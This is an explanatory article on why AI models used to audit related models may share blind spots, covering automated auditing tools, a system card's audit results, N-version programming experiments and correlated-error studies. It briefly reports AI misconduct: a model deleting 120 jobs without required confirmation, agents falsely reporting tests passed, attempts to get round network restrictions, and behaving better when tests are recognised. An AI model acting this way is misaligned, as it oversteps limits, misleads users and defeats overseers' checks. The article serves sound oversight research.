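# Shared blind spots when AI systems test related AI systems for failures

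## What it means for a tester and its target to share a blind spot

Automated auditing uses one AI model to search another for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The tester (also called the auditor, investigator or red-teamer) invents situations and tries to make the other model, the target, fail. Usually a further model, the judge, reads what the target did and decides whether it counts as a failure. Developers turned to this arrangement because the volume and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what people can test by hand, according to *Petri* (2025), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced an open-source auditing tool.

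The tester, the judge and the target can be closely related models. A developer can easily use its own earlier models, which are often among the most capable available. But if related models have the same blind spots, a tester may overlook the failures its target has.

In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a document describing the model and its tests. The company ran about 3,200 auditing sessions on each model it compared, based on roughly 1,600 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand. The two testers were a version of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and Mythos, from another line of Claude models. Mythos 5 acted as judge and scored every session on several dozen dimensions, from fraud to self-preservation. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and, with few exceptions, better than Mythos 5. Separate automated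 monitoring, mostly of use inside the company, detected rare attempts to get round network restrictions, but no overtly malicious acts or long-running strategic deception.

If the audit had found no failures (a clean search), the developer would have had to decide how much reassurance to take from that. Anthropic does take some. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer does not want) is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", which includes the audit. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had complained that most of an earlier release's system card was "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". For Opus 5, at least, Anthropic's experts also read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

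### Three places to lose a failure

To find a failure, someone must first think of a scenario in which it would appear. The tester must then provoke the behaviour by building the scenario convincingly and steering it the right way. Finally, the judge must recognise the target's behaviour as a failure. In Petri, a person starts the process with a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario, and models do the rest.

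A suspected fault in Opus 5 shows how each step can go wrong. Internal reports and early measurements at Anthropic suggested that, when the model directs other AI agents, it can pass their claims on to the user without checking them. For example, a helper agent might report that it ran the software tests and they all passed, when it never ran them, and the target might then tell the user that the tests passed.

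If no seed instruction puts the target in charge of helpers, the search won't test how it behaves in that role. Something close to this happened in Anthropic's audit. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the assessment, the model pointed out the audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents. Although Mythos 5 belongs to the target's own family, its catching the gap is only weak evidence against the concern about shared blind spots, because it could read internal channels that already contained the relevant reports. The gap also can't be attributed to the models being related, since people wrote most of the scenarios.

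When a seed instruction includes helpers, the tester has to write their reports. If it writes only true ones, the target relays true statements and the fault stays hidden. A tester that habitually takes "all tests passed" at face value may never write a false report. Anthropic had a simpler problem with eliciting behavior while building Petri. It wanted to learn whether targets would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, but the tester sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether targets followed instructions instead.

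Finally, suppose the helper lies and the target repeats the lie. The judge reads a transcript that may run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and ends in a tidy summary like one the judge might have written. It gives the session a good score. Anthropic warns that Petri's judge "may miss subtle forms of misalignment", and this lie would be an example.

One weak step is enough for a test to miss a failure. When people write the scenarios, as they mostly did for Opus 5, the models' relatedness can do harm mainly at the steps of provoking failures and judging responses.

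### How models come to be related

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no consistent character. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly.

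In interviews Anthropic held with Opus 5 during its training, the pretrained model gave widely varying and sometimes incoherent answers about its own situation. Most of the released model's views settled early in post-training and barely changed afterwards. Two models with the same base can therefore still differ a good deal, and two models with different bases may become alike if their post-training is similar.

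Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can also give models from different companies the same blind spots. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's efforts to stop outsiders from training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. When outsiders succeed, a rival's model is partly derived from Claude, though its name doesn't show this.

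A model family, meaning the models from one developer or built on one base model, is a rough guide to lineage, which consists of the base model, the training data, the post-training methods and any models whose outputs were used in training. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a broader term, "substrate", which also covers the tools a system calls, its safety filters and the computers that host it. On this account, two agents from different vendors can share a tool layer and its faults without sharing a model.

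### Blind spots, and what only looks like one

A blind spot is a class of failure that a tester or judge reliably misses. It is shared if the target has the failure and the tester or judge misses it because of something the two have in common. One way to check the cause is to substitute an equally capable tester that is unrelated to the target. If the new tester consistently finds the failure, the original tester probably missed it because it was related to the target.

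Confirmed examples of a shared blind spot are scarce, because confirming one requires independent knowledge that the failure is there. Petri's launch provided a possible example. Five models took turns as tester and as judge, in all 25 combinations, across 111 seed instructions and 14 targets. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets (GPT-5 itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic called this a potential bias. GPT-5 may miss the faults that OpenAI's training leaves behind, or it may favour a familiar style. Nobody had separately established which transcripts contained real failures, so it is also possible that GPT-5 was right and the other judges were too harsh.

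A shared weakness is a flaw that tester and target both have, but the tester may still be able to detect it in the target. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 does and slightly more often than Mythos 5. The flaw showed up even though a version of Opus 4.8 was one of the testers in that audit and Mythos 5 was the judge. In one transcript, a system message required the user's confirmation in the current turn before any deletion of data. In its written reasoning, Opus 5 treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation enough, and it deleted 120 jobs. A tester prone to the same excuses might even be good at writing situations that invite them.

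A tester can also miss failures because it lacks skill. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as tester in Petri, it confused its own role with the target's about 10% of the time, and in about 30% of transcripts it made at least one malformed tool call (a request to use a piece of software). A tester with these problems will miss failures in any developer's model. The remedy is a better tester or better instructions, and Anthropic got some improvement from better instructions.

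The search can also fail if the target behaves well because it recognises a test. Mowshowitz quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being under evaluation. Some misbehaviour then rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer using the model. Opus 5 voiced suspicions of being tested less often than earlier Claude models, for reasons unclear to Anthropic, but Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced them more often than any other recent Claude model.

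Using an unrelated tester would not obviously help here unless its scenarios were more convincing. Still, the relationship between tester and target may play some part. Petri's simulated users were recognizable by their vocabulary, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. A tester from the target's family may treat such wording as ordinary and leave it in, while the target detects it.

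### The argument in three premises

With those look-alikes set aside, the case against relying on related testers goes like this:

1. Related models share causes of error.
2. Those causes act on the tester's search as well as on the target's conduct.
3. So failures go undetected more often than the tester's general record suggests.

The third line is a conclusion, and it also assumes that the tester's record comes mostly from targets or failures that the shared causes did not affect. If a developer had measured the tester only on systems closely related to it, the record would already include the penalty.

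In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a more ambitious plan than today's audits, in which each generation of AI agents produces the evidence that the next is safe. Their premise is that agents trained on the same reward signal inherit its biases, and that shared weights and data add to the overlap, even if no agent intends to deceive. Ten papers by such agents, each concluding that the next model is safe, would look like ten separate reasons for confidence, but if all ten rest on one mistaken assumption, they fail together. Bowkis and colleagues grant that human researchers share biases too, but they expect that using AI agents as researchers will make errors more correlated.

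This argument includes no measurements. A large comparison of models' mistakes would test it by showing whether related models give the same wrong answers more often than unrelated models of equal ability. Experiments that pass a known flaw from one model to another would help establish the cause. One result on Opus 5 is suggestive, though it concerns preferences rather than errors. When Anthropic ranked thousands of tasks by how much each model preferred them, the ranking for Opus 5 agreed with that of Mythos 5, its judge, at 0.88, and with that of Opus 4.8 at 0.78.

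The premise most open to doubt is that the causes of the target's failures also affect the tester's search for them. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer this from studies of automated decisions. When several decision-makers use one model, people rejected by one tend to be rejected by all, so a blind spot in the target is likely to exist in its relative too. But making a decision is a different task from looking for bad decisions made by another model. Post-training gives a model its sense of acceptable conduct, and a judge with the same sense could well approve what the target does. On the other hand, the judge works from a written list of things to look for, and the 120 deleted jobs show that it can detect a fault its relatives commit.

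Controlled experiments could settle how far related systems share blind spots. They would keep the tester's ability fixed, vary only how closely it is related to the target, and have people label the transcripts. Petri's 25 combinations had roughly the right layout for the judging step but had no human labels.

A tester that shares its target's blind spots misses more failures than its record suggests. In a model by Ghanem and Al-Bander, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assume, without measuring it, that 90% of a same-family tester's misses have a cause in common with the target's. They also assume that the internal team reports what it finds only 60% of the time. The figure therefore shows what would follow if the overlap were heavy, but not whether it is. They also concede that reviewers with nothing in common still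 miss the same hard cases, so an unrelated tester would catch only part of what a related one misses.

The most direct evidence would come from planted flaws, which researchers train into a model on purpose so that they know what a tester should find. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours of this sort. Researchers could score one tester on planted flaws in both related and unrelated models. If the flaws are equally hard to find, the gap between the two scores estimates how much being related to the target hurts the tester's performance.

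Failures that surface after a search are also informative, but someone has to work out why the search missed them. Pilot users of Opus 5, inside and outside Anthropic, complained that the model made confident claims and later retracted them. The audit's published dimensions had no score for overconfidence, and Anthropic now plans to develop one. The gap was not a shared blind spot, because Opus 4.8, an older related model, could detect the problem when its task allowed it to report one. Anthropic's separate review of training transcripts, for which Opus 4.8 wrote the summaries, had identified overconfident answers as its clearest concern.

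## What probability theory says about testers that err together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used one language model to test another. From the late 1970s, some tried to make critical programs more reliable with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately. The system runs all N versions side by side and takes the majority's answer. The method is appealing because independent failure rates multiply. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on one input in a million.

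On the same reasoning, several researchers proposed running two versions of a program on very large numbers of inputs and assuming that both were right wherever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the correct answers. Each program then tests the other, and a mistake that both contain goes unnoticed. By the mid-1980s Airbus used paired programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used them for signalling around Gothenburg. Yet nobody had run an experiment designed to find out whether separately written programs fail independently.

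### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program that had already come through several million tests.

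Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The published failure counts imply that, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

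A common background does not explain much of this. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and testing catch idiosyncratic slips but miss common misconceptions.

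Four advocates of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that nobody had imposed a rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow for diversity. A later UCLA experiment, with six programs in six languages, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

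In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (around 1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that the six-language experiment had published no failure rates and had never tested independence. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had made two of their own program versions fail on the same input.

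The best answer to the critics came from programs written for a different experiment. NASA led that experiment, in which four universities produced twenty versions by a method close to the one used at UCLA, the kind the critics preferred. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that a group including Kelly ran the versions on about 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

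The critics had a stronger case when they doubted that the finding would generalize, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that it might not extend to other applications. Voting still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, from an average rate of 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, the voting system's rate would have been about 0.000001, so it failed some forty times as often as it would have under independence. Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems* describes design diversity as still controversial but practically mandatory in some industries. Opponents would rather spend the money on engineering one version better, and the two sides have no agreed way to estimate how much diversity improves reliability.

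Another study by Leveson, with Timothy Shimeall, had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggested as a plausible reason that people who construct test data commonly make the same errors as programmers. This bears directly on AI audits because it describes a blind spot shared by tester and target, although both were people.

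In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screen, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake involved two of the fifteen conditions, which require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

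Programs from different companies' tools made that same mistake. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools. Changing tools, and usually vendors too, lowered the share of exact matches only modestly, from about 65% to 55%. Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The remaining 419 failures most likely come from the shared mistake, which can survive a vote when two of the three programs make it. These results come from one specification and one run per configuration.

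### Why separate programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that errors can be correlated even when nobody copied anyone else or studied at the same university. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might have taken the job whose program would fail on input x. Pick two of them at random, with no link between the choices. On a given input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one input the failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and the chance of a joint failure in use is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average, and using the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²:

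P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that no program fails on 99 inputs in 100, and that a tenth of programs fail on the hundredth. The average program then fails on one input in a thousand, so independence would imply a joint failure rate of one in a million. The true rate is one in ten thousand, because one input in a hundred is hard and both programs fail on a hard input one time in a hundred. Assuming independence therefore underestimates joint failure by a factor of 100, even though the two programmers had only the task in common.

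Voting can even make things worse. On an input that more than half of the population gets wrong, a majority vote of three programs is more likely to fail than a single program, and the chance of failure rises with the number of voters. The same goes for panels of AI judges. If 60% of all available judges would pass a transcript of bad behaviour as harmless, a single judge picked at random passes it 60% of the time, a majority vote of three passes it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 73%.

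Coincident failures alone are therefore weak evidence of how closely two systems are related. Unrelated systems of equal skill also share failures, and a common lineage accounts only for the failures shared beyond that level. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give a rough way to separate the two effects. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, and the researchers compared the reliability gained by majority voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs by one model achieved 27% of the expected gain. Groups drawn from at least two models achieved 44%, so they still lost more than half of it. Some of that loss must come from Eckhardt and Lee's variance in difficulty, since the calculation treats all tests of a problem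 as equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions written by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, because what defeats a team working one way may be easy for a team working another way. The two programs fail together with probability

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

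where Cov is the covariance, positive when the two methods find the same inputs hard. If A struggles mostly where B does well, the covariance is negative, and the pair is then more reliable than independence would make it. Littlewood himself later conceded, with other colleagues, that for separately written programs this is unlikely to happen in practice.

### From writing programs to finding faults

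This is more plausible for testing. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to several ways of searching one program for faults, instead of several versions of a program. Here θ_A(i) is the chance that procedure A misses fault i, and the average is over the faults a program might contain.

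Suppose a tester applies procedure A twice, and the two applications are independent for each particular fault. If θ_A is the chance that A misses a given fault, the chance that both applications miss a randomly chosen fault is E[θ_A²]. This is at least the square of A's overall miss rate, and greater whenever faults differ in how hard they are for A to find, because a fault that A misses once is probably of a kind that A is bad at finding. Squaring the overall miss rate therefore makes repetition look more effective than it is whenever difficulty varies. For two different procedures A and B, the chance that both miss is the product of their overall miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which can be positive or negative.

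They quantified this with data from an earlier laboratory study of railway signalling software. Researchers had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and had planted eight faults in each of two programs. The study produced usable results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another was missed by 78% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. Over both programs, checkers missed 42.6% of faults on average and testers missed 48.3%.

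Two checkers working separately would together miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent. Two testers would miss 30.6%. One checker and one tester would miss 18.9%, less than the 20.6% expected for that pair under independence. The difficulties of the two methods were negatively correlated in one program and had a slightly positive covariance in the other, but mixing methods worked better in both. The sample was only sixteen faults, all planted and chosen so that either method could in principle detect them. Including faults that neither method can detect would have weakened the result.

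Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two procedures are equally good when each is applied twice, then applying each once is better than applying either one twice, even when the covariance is positive. The rule gives no guarantee when the procedures are not equally good, so an outsider that is a much worse tester may still be a poor choice for a second search.

### Tester and target

The same algebra fits an AI tester and its target, except that the two now have different jobs. Let f(x) be the chance that the target fails in situation x, and m(x) the chance that the tester misses a failure that occurs there, whether because it never thinks of the situation, can't provoke the failure or doesn't recognise it. (In an audit with a separate judge, m covers the judge's misses too.) Averaged over situations, the chance of an undetected failure is

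E[f × m] = E[f] × E[m] + Cov(f, m)

Suppose that in half of all situations the target fails 1% of the time and the tester misses 10% of failures, while in the other half the target fails 9% of the time and the tester misses 70%. Averaged across situations, the target fails 5% of the time and the tester misses 40% of failures, so if the two were independent, the probability of an undetected failure would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020. The actual probability is half of 0.01 × 0.1 plus half of 0.09 × 0.7, or 0.032. The difference of 0.012 is the covariance between the target's failure rate and the tester's miss rate.

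The tester misses 64% of this target's failures. Its average miss rate of 40% is accurate for failures spread evenly over situations, but nine in ten of this target's failures lie in the half where the tester is weak. A developer who measured the 40% elsewhere and applied it to this target would badly underestimate how many failures the tester misses.

Swapping the tester's two miss rates makes it miss fewer failures where the target is weak. Its average miss rate is still 40%, but the rate of undetected failures drops to 0.008. This formalizes the case where a shared weakness helps the tester. Lineage may raise or lower the covariance, and the algebra doesn't determine which.

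Only part of the 0.012 is due to lineage. An unrelated tester might also miss 40% on average, but 30% in the easy half and 50% in the hard half, since hard cases are somewhat hard for everyone. It would leave 0.024 undetected. Lineage would then account for the increase from 0.024 to 0.032, and ordinary difficulty for the remaining 0.004.

In the example, running the related tester a second time, with its chances in each situation unchanged, cuts undetected failures from 0.032 to about 0.022. An unrelated tester that misses 60% of failures in every situation is clearly worse on average, but using it for the second search would cut them to about 0.019. Any tester that misses fewer than 69% of the failures left by the first search is a better choice than a rerun. The rerun does poorly because the related tester has already found most of the failures it is good at finding.

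### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a severe failure, and that its tester catches 90% of such failures. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the failure, and the tester would find it in 90 of them. It would find nothing in the other 910, but 10 of those would have the failure. So if the tester finds nothing, the chance that the developer's model has the failure is 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

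Now suppose that half of the possible failures lie in a blind spot that the tester shares with the target. The tester never finds those but still catches 90% of the others. Of the hundred faulty models, it misses the fifty whose failures lie in the blind spot and five of the other fifty. It therefore finds nothing in 955 models, 55 of which are faulty, so the chance of a hidden failure after a clean search is 5.8%, about five times the naive figure.

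A second run of the same tester finds most of the five faulty models it missed by bad luck but none of the fifty in its blind spot, so the chance that a model that passes both runs is faulty falls to 5.3%. Further runs can find the last few unlucky misses, but they can't lower the chance below 50 in 950, which is also about 5.3%. If the second search instead uses a different tester, with a blind spot of the same size located independently of the first, about 30 faulty models go undetected and the chance falls to 3.3%.

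How much damage the blind spot does depends on its share of the possible failures:

| Share of failures in the blind spot | After one clean search | After two by the same tester | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.1% | approaches 0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

If a tester has a blind spot that covers even a tenth of the failures, any number of clean searches by that tester provide no more evidence than a single clean search by a tester without a blind spot.

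A tester that is blind to half of all failures and catches 90% of the rest has an overall detection rate of 45%, which a careful developer would have measured. Using that rate, the developer would correctly calculate a 5.8% chance that a failure remains after one search finds nothing. If the same tester searches again and finds nothing, a developer who treats the two searches as independent will calculate 3.3%, but the true answer is 5.3%. The lower figure would be correct for two testers with independent blind spots, but one tester used twice has the same blind spots both times. Measuring the average detection rate correctly therefore prevents overconfidence after one search, but not after repeated searches.

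In practice nobody knows what share of failures the blind spot covers. But the number of faulty models that slip through rises linearly with that share, so the developer can use the average of its guesses. If it thinks no blind spot and one covering half the failures are equally likely, the 25% row applies. The assumed 10% prior chance of a hidden failure matters at least as much. If that chance is 50% instead, it falls only to 35% after a clean search by the tester with the large blind spot, and further runs by the same tester never bring it below 33%.

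### Counting testers

Developers who use several testers or judges want to know how many they really have. A standard formula from statistics gives an answer for averages. Let n judges score the same transcript, each with an error of variance v, and let the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average score is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of k independent judges would have variance v/k, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

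k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.8 independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed the equivalent of 2 independent judges, which is 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, nine judges count as five independent ones.

The correlation has to be between the judges' errors, because two accurate judges will give similar scores simply by being right, which is not a problem. The formula also does not account for any bias that all judges share equally. If every judge scores every transcript one point too leniently, their remaining errors may still be uncorrelated, so k can be high even though the panel's average is a point off.

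For testers, k is only a rough guide, because one find is enough to refute the claim that the model is safe. In the example with the large blind spot, the misses of two runs of the same tester correlate at 0.82, so two runs count as 1.1 independent runs, which roughly matches the tiny gain from the second search. But quite different situations can produce the same correlation. Suppose nine testers each miss half of all failures, and the misses of any two correlate at 0.5. If all nine find or miss together on half of the failures and act independently on the rest, they all miss a given failure about 25% of the time, and a thousand testers would also miss about 25%. If failures instead range smoothly from almost always found to almost never found (following a beta distribution with both parameters at one half), all nine miss about 19% of the time, and the figure keeps falling with more testers.

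In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee objected to an earlier theory built around a correlation factor. They doubted that a single coefficient could capture how the chance of joint error varies from input to input, so they used a function θ(x) instead. An auditor who reports only an average correlation between testers does not show whether the joint error rate has a floor.

### Where language models break the assumptions

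Eckhardt and Lee assume that each programmer is drawn independently from one population. Language models that share part of their lineage don't meet this assumption. Two of them may fail together on a particular input more often than θ(x) × θ(x), because both learned the same wrong fact. Their overall rate of joint failure then exceeds the rate expected under independence by more than the variance of difficulty.

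Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that the early theories describe the average of randomly chosen pairs, not any particular pair, whereas an auditor has a particular pair. Defining f and m for one target and one tester avoids this problem. Because m is the chance that the tester misses a failure given that it occurs, the product f × m is exact without assuming independence. The assumption returns when someone estimates m from the tester's record with other models or with planted failures.

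The theory also assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution that reflects real use. An automated tester chooses its situations, adapts them to the target's latest answers and has some reason to favour unusual ones. This is usually an advantage, since random conversations would almost never reach a rare failure, but it makes the tester's score depend on which situations it chose, and a related tester may be weakest at choosing them. The calculation also breaks down if the target recognises tests and behaves well in them. Its failures in real use then never occur in the search, so m is effectively 1 for those failures, whichever tester is used.

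Difficulty also changes as developers correct what testers find, sometimes by further training. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off for pairs of programs, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the two less diverse. Something similar should happen to an audited model. In the example where the tester missed 64% of the target's failures, suppose the developer repairs everything it found, without side effects. The same tester will then miss 69% of what remains. It will find fewer failures after each round, partly because the model has improved and partly because the remaining failures are ones this tester tends to miss.

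The clean-search calculation assumes that a blind spot is absolute. Real ones are probably partial, and a developer can give the tester a new seed instruction, which a fixed testing procedure from the 1980s did not allow. Changing the wording alone may not help much. When Nogueira and colleagues asked the same models for step-by-step reasoning or for unconventional solutions, the overlap in failures barely changed, whereas switching models reduced it noticeably. But those prompts changed the style of the work, while a seed instruction that describes a specific failure gives the tester information it may have lacked. The comparison with programming provides little evidence of how well that works.

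The covariance is also hard to estimate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently, and that plausibility arguments are too weak to replace an experiment. Auditors of AI models face a milder form of this problem. To estimate how many failures fall in a shared blind spot, an auditor needs a list of failures compiled without the tester's help. The overlap between the failures found by several testers can supply part of that list, if the testers are different enough. For rare and severe failures, the list is likely to be short or empty, and then the 25% or 50% in the calculation above is a guess.

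## How often language models make the same mistakes

The argument against testing a model with a related one assumes that related models share causes of error. Public leaderboards offer an easy way to check this. They give many models the same exam questions, and some publish every answer, so anyone can count how often two models miss the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer.

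Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. Both draw on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in subjects from law to astronomy.

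Two models can agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Models picking at random among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time on HELM and about 13% of the time on Hugging Face. The actual averages were 60% and 42%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

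Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them apparently the other with vision added, unsurprisingly did so on 97% of the questions that both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from a company called Writer, did so on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A developer that chose a tester model because another company made it could end up with something very like a copy of its own model.

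### What makes two models err alike

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to the agreement rate when the other features stay fixed. The regression uses standard deviations as the unit of accuracy, so "one step" in what follows means one standard deviation above the leaderboard's average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
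| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not recorded |
| One model a step more accurate | +1.4 points | +5.5 points |
| Both models a step more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The accuracy rows matter most to a developer looking for a tester at another company. Switching companies removes the same-company effect and perhaps the architecture effect, but the accuracy effect remains because a tester has to be good to be useful. Based on the HELM figures, two models from different companies, each a step above average in accuracy, would share about 74% of their wrong answers, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. If the two above-average models came from the same company, the figure would be 76%, so choosing a tester from another company would reduce the share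 of wrong answers in common by two percentage points.

Choosing an unrelated tester helps more in the Hugging Face data than in HELM. On Hugging Face, the errors of two strong models that share a company and architecture would coincide about 59% of the time, compared with about 45% for two equally strong models that share neither. The gap is probably larger there because the leaderboard contains many adaptations of the same open models. HELM, with its larger companies and proprietary models, looks more like the market in which a developer would choose a tester.

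The estimates are less precise than their tiny standard errors suggest, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, and pairs that share a model aren't independent.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared 450 of the scores with their own hand ratings. This task is closer to judging than an exam is. The models' errors again correlated strongly, at around 0.65 for an average pair. The correlation was 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which was not statistically significant, and better models again had more similar errors. However, the errors were measured against one small team's opinions of the résumés, so models that agree with each other but not with the team may sometimes be right.

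### A measure that allows for accuracy

Kim's measure ignores every question that at least one model got right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), designed to use all the questions without rating two models as similar just because both are accurate. It replaces an older measure, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Error consistency treats two models that always give different wrong answers as perfectly alike, and it ignores how confident the models are.

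The calculation has three steps. The observed agreement comes from the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, multiply the two models' probabilities for an option, add up the products over the options, and then average over questions:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The observed agreement between two models is the chance that they would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If only the final answers are available, each model's chosen option gets probability 1, and the observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer.

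Next comes the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same quality. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each gives to the correct option, which for a well-calibrated model is close to its accuracy, and let k be the number of options:

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The first product covers both being right. The second covers both being wrong and landing on the same wrong option by luck. Finally, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

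CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 78% of questions, their CAPA score is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), about 0.37. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, a negative score means they agree less often than that, and 1 means their answers are identical.

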